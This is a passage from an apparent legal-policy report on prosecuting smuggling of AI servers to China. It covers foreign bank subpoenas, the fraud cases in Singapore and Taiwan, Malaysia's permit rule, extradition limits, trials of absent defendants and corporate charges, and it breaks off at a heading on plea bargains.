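Prosecutors also have unusual power over foreign banks. A dollar payment from Hong Kong to a California server dealer normally passes through a US bank, whose records a grand jury can subpoena. For records held abroad, federal law lets the Justice Department subpoena any foreign bank that handles dollar payments through an account at a US bank, known as a correspondent account. Since 2021, these subpoenas have covered records of any account at the foreign bank, and a conflict with foreign secrecy law alone does not defeat them.

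The appeals court that decided Burden's case had already upheld a broad use of this power in *In re Sealed Case* (2019). Prosecutors investigating the financing of North Korea's weapons program wanted records from three Chinese banks. The banks replied that Chinese law forbade them to comply and that the United States should use the mutual assistance agreement. The court upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day for each bank. It accepted that the agreement was unlikely to work, because China had produced records for only about 15 of roughly 50 such requests over the previous decade.

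The threat works best against a bank that needs access to dollars. It helps little if the buyer paid a Malaysian intermediary in yuan or cryptocurrency.

Some companies under investigation provide foreign evidence themselves. When prosecutors investigated United Technologies and two of its subsidiaries over exports of military helicopter software to China, the companies produced foreign witnesses and documents that prosecutors would otherwise have had to request by treaty, according to Fayhee and colleagues. A multinational chip distributor that depends on US suppliers has the same incentive to cooperate, but a shell company formed for a single deal does not.

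Undercover agents create new evidence instead of looking for old records. An agent who poses as a server dealer can record a buyer's instructions, then testify and be cross-examined in a US courtroom. The buyer may claim entrapment. If the government induced the crime, prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the buyer was already willing to commit it. Undercover work also helps little with shipments that left years ago, unless the buyer talks about them.

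CNAS proposes paying whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. One SEC program gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their reports lead to, and a bill introduced in the Senate in April 2025 would create a similar program for export controls. A reward could persuade an employee of a Malaysian data center to tell BIS where missing servers went, without involving a foreign ministry. But rewards would probably help more with starting cases than with proving them. Someone would still need to authenticate the employee's copies of company records, the employee might not want to testify in public, and a defense lawyer would use the reward to attack the employee's credibility. An employee in mainland China would also risk punishment under its blocking laws.

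Cooperating defendants can explain events in several countries, and they have a strong reason to appear in court because the judge can consider their help at sentencing. Prosecutors may do best to ask the judge to postpone a cooperator's sentencing until the other defendants have gone to trial. If the cooperator is a foreigner who will be deported after a short sentence, then before deportation, prosecutors also need to serve a subpoena and arrange the cooperator's return to the US.

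## When a transit country prosecutes instead

A transit country may also open its own criminal case. Its police can search offices that US agents cannot enter, but its courts may need the same documents and defendants that a US prosecutor wants.

Local prosecutors usually cannot charge anyone with breaking the US chip rule itself, because courts enforce their own country's criminal law and the United States adopted the rule alone. Many countries base their control lists on lists that exporting states negotiate together, such as that of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Those negotiated lists do not include the performance thresholds that BIS set for AI chips in 2022.

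Prosecutors therefore have to find another offense. In Singapore and Taiwan, they have relied on lies that the defendants allegedly told to get the servers.

### The fraud case in Singapore

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia. On February 26, 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, seized records and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day, prosecutors charged three men with fraud: Alan Wei, the chief executive of Aperia; Aaron Woon, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national. A week later they accused Wei and Woon of also deceiving Super Micro. The charge sheets, quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore adds charges for duo held in server fraud case* (2025), allege a false promise that the servers would go only to the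 authorized recipient.

Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, described fraud as making false statements to induce someone to do what they otherwise would not have done, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Prosecutors must prove that the defendants dishonestly told a supplier something false about the servers. For Wei and Woon, they must also prove a conspiracy. They do not have to prove that the servers needed a US license or reached China. It could be enough to show that Aperia promised to use the servers itself while planning to resell them to a company in Kuala Lumpur.

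The defendants still have possible defenses. A cloud company that buys servers and rents out their computing power might honestly call itself the end user. A buyer may change plans after placing an order, and a promise that was honest when the buyer made it is not fraud. They could also argue that the supplier's sales staff knew the real plan, so the statements deceived nobody.

Prosecutors told the court in March 2025 that the transactions were worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Epoch AI attributes $250 million of this to Aperia and $140 million to Li, and lists these amounts as about 10,000 and 5,600 H100s. Both work out at $25,000 per chip, so Epoch AI seems to have estimated the number of chips from the dollar values. The real number could be quite different if the servers held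 other chip models.

The court adjourned the case from March to May 2025 and then to August while the investigation continued. Shanmugam had warned that Singapore needed information from the United States and Malaysia, and that the final charges would depend on what it received. In April 2026, prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) announced a much larger set of charges that July, including the first against companies. Prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, in November.

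| Defendants | What they allegedly did | Main charges | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Woon and Lim | Told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user | Fraud and money laundering | 20 years per fraud count, 10 per laundering count |
| Li | Told Super Micro in November 2023 that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out, and posed as its employee | Fraud and fraudulent trading | 20 years per fraud count, 7 for fraudulent trading |
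| Shi | Consented to two other companies' acquiring 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions | 41 money laundering counts | 10 years per count |

The police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. They allege that about S$38 million of the money Wei used to buy it came from crime.

The charges against Shi treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe this. The approach lets prosecutors charge someone at the next company in the chain without finding out where the servers went after that. But it depends on Aperia having lied to its suppliers, because otherwise the servers are not criminal proceeds.

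By November 13, 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. No verdict appears to have been made public by early December, 21 months after the first charges.

### The indictments in Taiwan

In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung brought charges involving 130 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports nine defendants, including an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang and two people from Super Micro. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight.

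The Taiwanese news report *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰* (何, 2026) notes that sending the servers from Taiwan to China was not directly illegal in Taiwan, although US rules applied. Prosecutors instead charged breach of trust and forgery, according to *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (三立新聞網, 2026). They also charged three defendants under the Securities and Exchange Act with stripping assets from one of the companies involved.

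Prosecutors allege that Flying Tiger Technology used false documents to convince Super Micro that the servers would be installed in Taiwan. Nvidia's staff were supposed to visit any customer buying more than eight such servers, but Chang allegedly authorized releasing the chips. Prosecutors say 74 servers then reached China, 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56. 三立新聞網's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* (2026) puts the alleged profit at more than NT$680 million, or roughly US$20 million.

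Breach of trust applies to people who manage someone else's affairs and breach their duty for gain or to cause harm. It fits an employee who helps a buyer get around the employer's checks. But Taiwan's Criminal Code also requires harm to the employer's property or other interests, and the defense could argue that Nvidia and Super Micro lost nothing because the buyer paid for the servers. A forgery charge avoids that argument because prosecutors can focus on the documents' contents and whether they could have caused harm.

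The investigation took about three months, much less time than Singapore's. One likely reason is that many of the documents, the suppliers' local staff and the 56 stopped servers were in Taiwan. By late July, seven suspects were in custody, according to TechNews' *內鬼抓到了！涉嫌走私輝達高階 AI 晶片至中國，輝達經理羈押禁見* (2026). Prosecutors want the maximum five-year sentence for four defendants, including Chang. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees, and Nvidia says it is working with Taiwan to resolve the allegations. No court appears to have announced a verdict by early December 2026.

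### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia has gone beyond fraud law. Its Strategic Trade Act requires permits for listed goods that are exported or only pass through the country. In July 2025, the trade ministry extended this requirement to high-performance AI chips of US origin. It used section 12, a "catch-all" provision for unlisted goods that someone knows or reasonably suspects will serve a restricted purpose.

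Since then, Malaysian prosecutors have had a local offense to charge that closely resembles the American one. It should be easier to prove in one respect, because chips leaving Malaysia need a permit whatever their destination. But if a court reads section 12 narrowly, prosecutors may have to prove what the exporter knew or suspected.

The permit rule could also help US prosecutors by making it easier to meet Malaysia's dual criminality requirement, but it does not help with chips that left Malaysia in 2024, before the rule existed.

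Malaysian customs has used the rule to stop shipments. In June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On October 15 they seized another 30, worth about $12.2 million. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts and called in a Malaysian firm to assist the investigation. Neither report mentions charges, and no prosecution over AI chips under the act or the permit rule appears to have been made public by early December.

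Finding chips that have already left Malaysia is harder. Teoh (2026) notes in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that importers do not need a license for AI chips and that data centers do not have to disclose their end users. Investigators therefore have no license file showing who promised to keep which chips in the country.

### The governments' own reasons

Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). But it expects companies to take such controls into account and says it will act against those that use fraud to evade them. The ministry's stated reason is to protect Singapore's reputation as a trusted business hub, and in 2025 a trade minister gave another reason, to keep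 the country's access to leading-edge technology.

Shanmugam also said that Singapore can do only so much because its police cannot see what happens to servers after they leave. Singapore asked the United States for information and says it received little. Its police first told US authorities in July 2025 that Super Micro's cooperation was limited, and they repeated the request several times from September. The ministry does not explain the limited US response, but US prosecutors may have been protecting their own work, since the Departments of Commerce and Justice say that the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation of Megaspeed after June 2025. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that the two governments have since agreed to keep communicating about the investigations.

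Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, described the country as a trading nation that welcomes investment and wants companies to follow the rules. Data centers made up 43.9% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, and people in the industry estimate that about half of the data centers' capacity serves the Chinese market. A strict investigation could drive away those customers. But if Malaysia does too little, it could lose its supply of chips. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new data centers had stalled because of the expected US controls.

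On November 10, the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later, the ministry said it had never cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. Anwar said the same day that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. But in March 2025, Shanmugam said Singapore had asked Malaysia for information about the servers in its fraud case. Both statements could be true if Singapore asked informally or about other companies.

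### How a foreign case affects a US one

The main benefit for US prosecutors is evidence they could not have seized themselves. The records from the 22 locations in Singapore may include messages about where the servers went after Malaysia. Investigators in Taiwan can match the serial numbers of the 56 stopped servers to sales records. Defendants who plead guilty there may also be willing to testify against a US supplier or a Chinese buyer, although they would still have to travel to the United States or give a deposition.

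A prosecution in the transit country can also delay access to that evidence. Prosecutors there have good reason to keep original records and witnesses until their own trial is over, and Malaysia must refuse requests that could prejudice a Malaysian case.

Defendants may be unavailable for even longer if they are convicted. The extradition treaty between the United States and Singapore, which Britain signed in 1931, postpones extradition for anyone facing trial for a different offense until the trial ends and they have served any sentence. If Wei were convicted of fraud and received ten years, a US court might have to wait most of that time to try him for an export offense. US prosecutors could still indict him in the meantime. For an export in November 2023, when the alleged false statements began, they would normally have until November 2028 to do so.

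The foreign case would not itself bar a US trial. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that separate governments can each prosecute the same conduct under their own laws. But the treaty bars extradition for an offense that Singapore has already tried, so Wei could fight extradition by arguing that the US charges were about the same fraud.

A local investigation sometimes keeps a suspect in the country only briefly. Singapore kept the passport of Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, for eight months, then returned it in February 2026 after finding insufficient evidence of false declarations. Huang left the same day. US prosecutors had not announced charges by then, so any later attempt to arrest Huang would have to begin in another country.

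Prosecutors in the two countries may also need different accounts of the same sale. Singapore's prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived Super Micro, while a US prosecutor might want to show that someone inside a supplier knew about the plan. If a salesperson tells the Singapore police that Aperia's promises seemed genuine, a defense lawyer in the United States could use that statement to argue that the salesperson never joined a conspiracy.

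Even a conviction in Singapore may not help much with an ECRA count. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, US prosecutors generally cannot use one person's conviction to prove the facts against another. They could use Wei's conviction against him, but only to prove facts essential to the verdict. The conviction could establish that he lied about the end user but not that any server reached China.

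A Taiwanese judgment might contain more, because the indictment describes the routes and judges there explain their findings in writing. In Singapore, a defendant who pleads guilty must admit to a written statement of facts. If that statement included the servers' destination, US prosecutors could offer it against the same defendant as an admission. But Singapore's prosecutors can prove fraud without the destination, and a defendant who could still face US charges has good reason to keep it out of the statement.

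## Reaching defendants in China

The United States can ask Singapore to extradite a suspect (surrender the person for trial), though it may have to wait for a local sentence to end. But it has no extradition treaty with mainland China, where some of the alleged organizers live. US courts cannot try people who never appear, so prosecutors must either wait for a suspect to travel or charge a company, which can appear through a lawyer.

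### Extradition from China, Hong Kong and Taiwan

An extradition treaty with China would not help much in chip cases. China's Extradition Law already allows the government to surrender suspects without a treaty if the other country promises to do the same. But the law forbids surrendering Chinese nationals and requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and buying an Nvidia server is not a crime in China. The United States would also struggle to make the promise, because US law generally allows extradition only under a treaty. A treaty would mainly help with suspects who are not Chinese nationals, such as an American dealer who fled to Shanghai, and even then prosecutors would need a charge that matched a Chinese offense.

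Hong Kong used to surrender suspects to the United States under an agreement that took effect in 1998. The US government suspended it in August 2020 because of the national security law, the same week that Hong Kong suspended the agreement on evidence. Reviving the surrender agreement might not be enough, because it lets Hong Kong refuse to hand over Chinese nationals in cases that affect China's foreign affairs or essential public interests. Beijing would probably treat chip smuggling as such a case.

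Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States either. The 2002 agreement between their unofficial offices covers evidence but not the surrender of suspects, and Taiwan's Extradition Act generally forbids handing over its own nationals. Taiwan can prosecute them itself, as it is doing in the Keelung case.

### No trial without the defendant

Rule 43 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires defendants to be present at their first court hearing, when they enter a plea, throughout the trial and at sentencing. If they attend the start of the trial and then flee, the judge can finish it without them.

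In *Crosby v. United States* (1993), the defendant attended the pretrial hearings in a fraud case but disappeared before the trial began. The judge held the trial without him, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because Rule 43 allows a trial to continue without a defendant but not to start without one. The decision applies even more clearly to someone in Shenzhen who has never entered a US courtroom.

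The Court did not decide whether the Constitution also forbids trying defendants who never appear in court, so Congress could try to change the rule. But prosecutors would have to argue that a defendant who never appeared had given up the right to confront witnesses. Even if they succeeded and won a conviction, they could not imprison the person while he or she remained in China. Some countries would also refuse to extradite the person later without a promise of a new trial.

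### What an indictment still achieves

An indictment stops the five-year limitation clock for the people and offenses it covers. If a grand jury indicts a buyer in 2026 over a 2025 shipment, prosecutors can still try the buyer in 2036. A separate statute suspends the clock for anyone "fleeing from justice", but many courts require proof that the person meant to avoid arrest or prosecution. A buyer who has always lived in Shenzhen could argue that they never fled, so an indictment is safer for prosecutors than relying on that statute.

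The constitutional right to a speedy trial still applies after that. In *Doggett v. United States* (1992), a man indicted on drug charges went abroad, returned and lived openly in the United States for about six years before agents noticed. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the government's negligence had caused most of the delay. Fugitives who know about the charges and stay in China would have a much weaker argument. The risk of dismissal is greater with a sealed indictment, which the court keeps secret, because the defendant may not know about it. Prosecutors would then need to show they had made a serious effort to find the person.

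An indictment also makes travel risky for the defendant. The court can issue an arrest warrant, and the United States can ask Interpol to circulate a red notice, which is a request for police in member countries to locate and provisionally arrest the person. Each country decides whether to comply. A defendant can avoid arrest by staying in China, but someone who buys servers across Southeast Asia would have to give up many business trips to do so.

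Sealing the indictment makes an arrest more likely because the suspect may keep traveling. Announcing it warns the suspect, but also banks and suppliers that might otherwise keep dealing with that person. Prosecutors may have little choice but to unseal an indictment that charges several people once one of them is in court, because that defendant needs to see the charges.

Prosecutors can sometimes seize a fugitive's money as well. The Supreme Court held in *Kaley v. United States* (2014) that defendants cannot challenge a grand jury's finding of probable cause in order to free frozen assets. Prosecutors can also bring a civil forfeiture case against the money without a conviction, but they must show by a preponderance of the evidence that it came from the crime. A judge can refuse to hear a claim from an owner who is deliberately avoiding a related criminal case, or from a company whose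 majority shareholder is doing so.

Suppose a trader in Shenzhen deposits $3 million in smuggling profits at a Singapore bank that has an account in New York. US law lets prosecutors seize up to $3 million from the New York account and leave the bank to recover it from the trader. Prosecutors would still have to trace the trader's deposit to the smuggling. They could not use this method if the trader kept the money in yuan at a Chinese bank with no US account.

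### Four defendants in the Super Micro case

Of the four defendants in the Super Micro case, one is preparing for trial, one has pleaded guilty and two are fugitives. A grand jury indicted the first three on March 17, 2026, and the court unsealed the charges two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). On December 8, prosecutors announced a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, as the new defendant.

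| Defendant | Alleged role | Plea | Status | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw, US citizen | Super Micro's co-founder, who arranged sales to hidden Chinese buyers | Not guilty | Released on a $5 million bond | Trial set for March 2027 |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Broker and "fixer" who helped stage dummy servers | Guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026 | Was negotiating bail in April 2026 | Sentencing in September 2027 |
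| Ruei-Tsang Chang, Taiwanese citizen | Manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office who took part in the scheme | None | Fugitive | No trial unless Chang appears |
| Shuwei Shao, Chinese citizen | Financed servers and coordinated their shipment to China | None | Fugitive, believed to be in China | No trial unless Shao appears |

Liaw's trial was due to start on November 2, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The judge postponed it after Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Liaw's lawyer had argued that the company's response could include documents that mattered to the defense. The new indictment could cause another delay because Liaw's lawyers now have to prepare for allegations about Megaspeed. No later date had been announced when prosecutors unsealed the indictment.

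Liaw, Chang and Shao each face three counts, for conspiring to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the Justice Department's announcement and news reports, describes the new evidence. In late February 2025, the server maker paused sales to Megaspeed during compliance checks. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass them. Prosecutors say Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company and wrote in a text that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

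That text is strong evidence that Liaw knew someone was hiding the buyer from the company, but weaker evidence that Liaw knew the servers were going to China, because Megaspeed had data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Liaw could claim to have believed the servers would stay there and that the deception was only meant to get around a company rule. Prosecutors would answer with other messages, or with proof that Liaw knew who Megaspeed's customers were. They allege those customers included a Chinese conglomerate with military ties.

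Some of the other messages are ambiguous. In July 2025, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly to "Catch up the early market share!", which an honest salesperson could also have written. Liaw later sent Shao a screenshot of an October 2025 newspaper article about whether China was buying banned chips through Megaspeed, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji. The exchange suggests that both knew about the suspicion by then, but it doesn't show what Liaw knew when arranging the orders in the spring.

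Liaw's lawyers could also blame people who are not in court to contradict them, by saying that Chang handled the customer or that Shao lied about where the servers would go. Prosecutors can use Liaw's messages against Liaw, and can probably use Shao's replies as a co-conspirator's statements. But they cannot offer Shao a shorter sentence in return for testimony, or obtain any records Shao keeps in China.

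Sun's testimony could fill some of these gaps. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027, six months after Liaw's trial is due to begin. Sun therefore has a strong reason to cooperate until the trial is over.

If Shao or Chang appeared after Liaw's trial, prosecutors would have to prove their case again. They generally could not use Sun's testimony from the first trial, because the new defendant would not have had a chance to cross-examine Sun. If the defendant appeared ten years later, prosecutors would need to find Sun and hope that Sun still remembered the conversations.

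### The dummy servers as evidence

The dummy servers could be some of the best evidence in the trial. Prosecutors allege that members of the group put non-working replicas in a warehouse so that inspectors would think the real servers were still there. Constantin reports that they allegedly used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers, and that the Justice Department released surveillance pictures that it says show Sun and a broker preparing the replicas. AsiaOne reports that Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection in December 2025.

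A room full of replica servers is much harder for an owner to explain than an empty room. Jurors could infer that the real servers were gone and that the people who staged the replicas wanted to hide it. The replicas alone would not prove that the servers were in China, because the group might have sold them to an unauthorized buyer in Indonesia.

The replicas are also good evidence of willfulness. Someone who stages fake servers for a US export official almost certainly knows that a US rule is at stake, whereas lying to a supplier may only be an attempt to get around a sales policy. This evidence applies only to people who took part in the staging or knew about it. To use it against Liaw, prosecutors would have to show a connection to the plan.

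Liaw's lawyers could also argue that Sun's group staged the replicas as a separate cover-up after the conspiracy had ended, and ask the judge to exclude what its members said at the time. The shipments that prosecutors specifically place in China date from April and May 2025, but the inspection took place that December. In *Grunewald v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that covering up a crime after a conspiracy has achieved its main aims does not automatically extend the conspiracy.

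Prosecutors can reasonably answer that the group needed to pass inspections to keep buying, so hiding the missing servers may have been part of the plan from the start. Super Micro's compliance inspectors allegedly saw dummy servers in August 2025, a month after Liaw asked Shao for another order. If Sun testifies that Liaw knew about the dummies by then, it will be much harder to argue that the cover-up was separate.

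### Arrests in third countries

Prosecutors' best chance of trying someone like Shao is an arrest in a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States. These treaties usually let the United States ask for a provisional arrest and then send the full paperwork within a fixed period, often 45 or 60 days. A local court checks whether the request meets the treaty's requirements, and a minister normally makes the final decision.

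The United States has extradition treaties with Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Japan, but not with Indonesia, Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates. The treaties' terms vary. Singapore's 1931 treaty lists the offenses it covers, which include obtaining goods by false pretenses but not breaking export controls. US prosecutors might therefore have to request a suspect's extradition for fraud.

Prosecutors may be unable to win an ECRA conviction even when extradition succeeds. Under a principle called specialty, the United States can generally try a person only for the offenses for which the other country granted extradition. If Singapore surrendered a buyer for fraud but refused on the ECRA count, prosecutors could not add that count later without Singapore's consent, and Singapore would have the same reasons to refuse.

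Third-country arrests sometimes work. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 after he traveled there to meet an engineer from a US aircraft-engine maker. Belgium extradited Xu that October, and an Ohio jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiring to steal trade secrets and commit economic espionage. Those crimes are easier to match with a European offense than an unlicensed chip export is. Xu received a 20-year sentence, but the United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

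The case of Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the telecom company Huawei, shows how long an extradition can take. Canadian police arrested Meng at Vancouver's airport in December 2018 on a US charge of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. Meng argued that there was no dual criminality because Canada no longer had similar sanctions against Iran. In May 2020, a Canadian judge rejected this argument because lying to a bank in a way that put it at risk could be fraud in Canada. The ruling settled what seemed to be the hardest point for US prosecutors, but arguments on other points continued for more than a year.

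China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, nine days after Meng's arrest. In September 2021, US prosecutors agreed to defer Meng's prosecution, and Meng admitted the facts in a written statement but pleaded not guilty. Meng flew home, China freed the two Canadians, and the United States later dropped the charges. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, call the exchange a prisoner swap. Meng spent almost three years under restrictions in Vancouver but never stood trial in the United States.

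The attempt to extradite Mohammad Abedini failed much faster. US prosecutors accused Abedini, an Iranian engineer, of conspiring to obtain US technology for a company that made navigation systems for Iranian drones. Italian police arrested him in Milan on December 16, 2024, and three days later Iran detained an Italian journalist, Cecilia Sala. Iran released Sala on January 8, and Italy's justice minister asked for Abedini's release four days later. The ministry said that the main sanctions charge had no equivalent in Italian law and that there was not enough evidence for the others.

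The legal reason is more worrying for chip prosecutors, because an ECRA charge over chips has much the same weakness as the sanctions charge. It is hard to know how much the legal reason mattered in Italy, because the minister acted before a court had ruled on extradition and just after Iran had freed Sala. Abedini returned to Iran and was still a fugitive in July 2026, when US prosecutors won the conviction of a co-defendant.

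Prosecutors can reduce the legal risk by charging false statements or fraud alongside the ECRA count, and by waiting until the suspect enters a country whose law closely matches the charges. They can do less about Chinese retaliation. A small country that arrests a Chinese executive has to consider the risk to its citizens in China and its trade with China, while most of the benefit goes to the United States. Shao would be a particularly difficult case because one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar, according to the Justice Department (AFP, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

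### Charging a company instead

Prosecutors can avoid the problem of absent individuals by charging the company that employs them. Rule 43 lets a company attend its trial through a lawyer, so none of its executives has to enter the United States. But prosecutors first have to serve the company with a summons, which orders it to appear.

Until December 2016, Rule 4 required prosecutors to deliver the summons to an officer or agent of the company and, in most cases, also mail a copy to an address in the United States. A foreign company with no US address could therefore argue that it had not been properly served, even if it knew about the charges. The amended rule allows service abroad by any means "that gives notice". If a company ignores the summons, the judge may take any action authorized by US law, but the rule does not list those actions. The amendment did not change Rule 43, so prosecutors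 still have no clear way to try a company that refuses to send a lawyer.

Three cases against Chinese companies ended very differently. None was about AI chips.

| Company | Main accusation | What happened in court | Outcome | Time since charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip maker | Conspiring to steal secrets from the US company Micron | It sent lawyers to a trial before a judge without a jury | Acquittal in February 2024 | About 5 years |
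| Pangang Group, a state-owned steelmaker, and three subsidiaries | Conspiring to obtain DuPont's method for making a white pigment | Lawyers fought over service and immunity | Dismissal in July 2026, without a trial | About 14 years |
| Huawei and three subsidiaries | Deceiving banks, violating sanctions and stealing trade secrets | They sent lawyers to a jury trial | Conviction on 10 of 12 counts in November 2026 | Almost 8 years |

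The Pangang case shows why prosecutors wanted the new service rule. A grand jury indicted the companies in 2012, but a judge in California twice ruled that prosecutors had not served them properly. After the rule changed, the Ninth Circuit let the case continue in *In re Pangang Group* (2018). The court reasoned that the companies plainly had notice because they had sent lawyers to argue that they did not have to appear.

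Pangang then claimed immunity as a company owned by the Chinese state. In *Türkiye Halk Bankasi v. United States* (2023), a case about a Turkish bank, the Supreme Court had held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act does not protect state-owned companies from criminal charges, but it left open whether older, judge-made rules might protect them. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit rejected Pangang's claim under those rules too. The government had won on both service and immunity, but the case ended the next year without a trial. Prosecutors had at least convicted Walter Liew, who sold the pigment technology to Pangang, in 2014. He was a California businessman, so he had been within their reach from the start.

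Fujian Jinhua appeared in court and was acquitted. Prosecutors had charged it in 2018 along with its Taiwanese partner, United Microelectronics, and three people who had worked for that partner. United Microelectronics pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2020, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to cooperate. The three never stood trial in the United States. Even with the partner's help, prosecutors failed to prove Jinhua's guilt to the judge beyond a reasonable doubt. A company's knowledge and intent come only from its people, so prosecutors who charge a company must still prove what particular employees knew.

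Prosecutors had more advantages in their case against Huawei. Two of the convicted subsidiaries, Futurewei and Huawei Device USA, are American, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations, Fraud, Conspiracy* (2026). Some of the banks that Huawei deceived also operated in the United States, and former employees testified. Jurors still acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiracy to obstruct justice. Huawei's lawyers say the company will appeal the convictions.

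The Huawei case is the best precedent for charging a company instead of its executives, but it may not closely resemble a chip case. A front company in Hong Kong usually has no American staff or long history with US banks, and it may have only one director, who is also the fugitive.

A company can also take part in a case without risking much. Prosecutors charged the Russian company Concord Management in 2018 with helping to interfere in US elections. Its American lawyers appeared in court and demanded the government's evidence. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2020, partly because they feared that Concord would learn how the government investigated such operations and then ignore any verdict. Prosecutors would face the same risk if they charged a Chinese server buyer using evidence from informants or intercepted messages.

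### What a verdict against an absent company can enforce

A court cannot imprison a company, so the main punishments are fines and forfeiture. ECRA allows a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. Another statute allows a fine of up to twice the gain from the crime, so a company that made $40 million could owe $80 million. The Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that jurors must find any fact that raises the maximum fine, so prosecutors who proved a conspiracy but not how much the company earned from it might be limited to the ECRA maximum.

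Even after convicting a company, the US government may be unable to collect the fine. It can take the company's US property, including bank accounts, buildings and debts that American customers owe it. But foreign courts generally refuse to collect another country's criminal fines, and a Chinese court would have no reason to make an exception. If a front company keeps its money in Shenzhen, the government may collect nothing from an $80 million fine.

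Sisak and Neumeister report that the court could order Huawei to pay billions of dollars when it sentences the company in September 2027. Huawei can afford to pay, but the government may have trouble collecting. Huawei's American subsidiaries are easier to reach, though each is liable only for its own sentence. The judge could also put the convicted companies on probation for up to five years and order them to follow a compliance program. US officials could check compliance at an office in California but not at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen.

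A conviction can also lead to trade restrictions, which do not require the company's cooperation. BIS can deny export privileges for up to 10 years to anyone convicted under ECRA, which makes it illegal for other companies to supply them with goods covered by the EAR. But BIS can impose similar restrictions without a conviction by adding a company to its Entity List of foreign buyers that need special licenses. Freifeld (2026) notes in *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* that the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, seven years before the verdict. BIS listed Fujian Jinhua in 2018, and its acquittal in 2024 did not automatically remove it from the list.

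## Why cases end in pleas to lesser counts

Huawei contested its charges before a jury, but few federal defendants do. The Supreme Court noted in *Missouri v. Frye* (2012) that 97 percent of federal convictions come from guilty pleas, and the known convictions in US AI chip cases have all followed pleas. In several of them, the defendant pleaded guilty to an offense other than an ECRA violation.

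Prosecutors may accept a plea to a lesser count because their evidence on the more serious one is weak. Suppose they can prove that a dealer lied on an export form but have little evidence that the dealer knew the servers would continue to China. If an ECRA count goes to trial, prosecutors may lose it, while the dealer risks a long sentence if convicted. Both sides can avoid these risks by agreeing on a charge that does not depend on that knowledge.

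### What the other charges leave out

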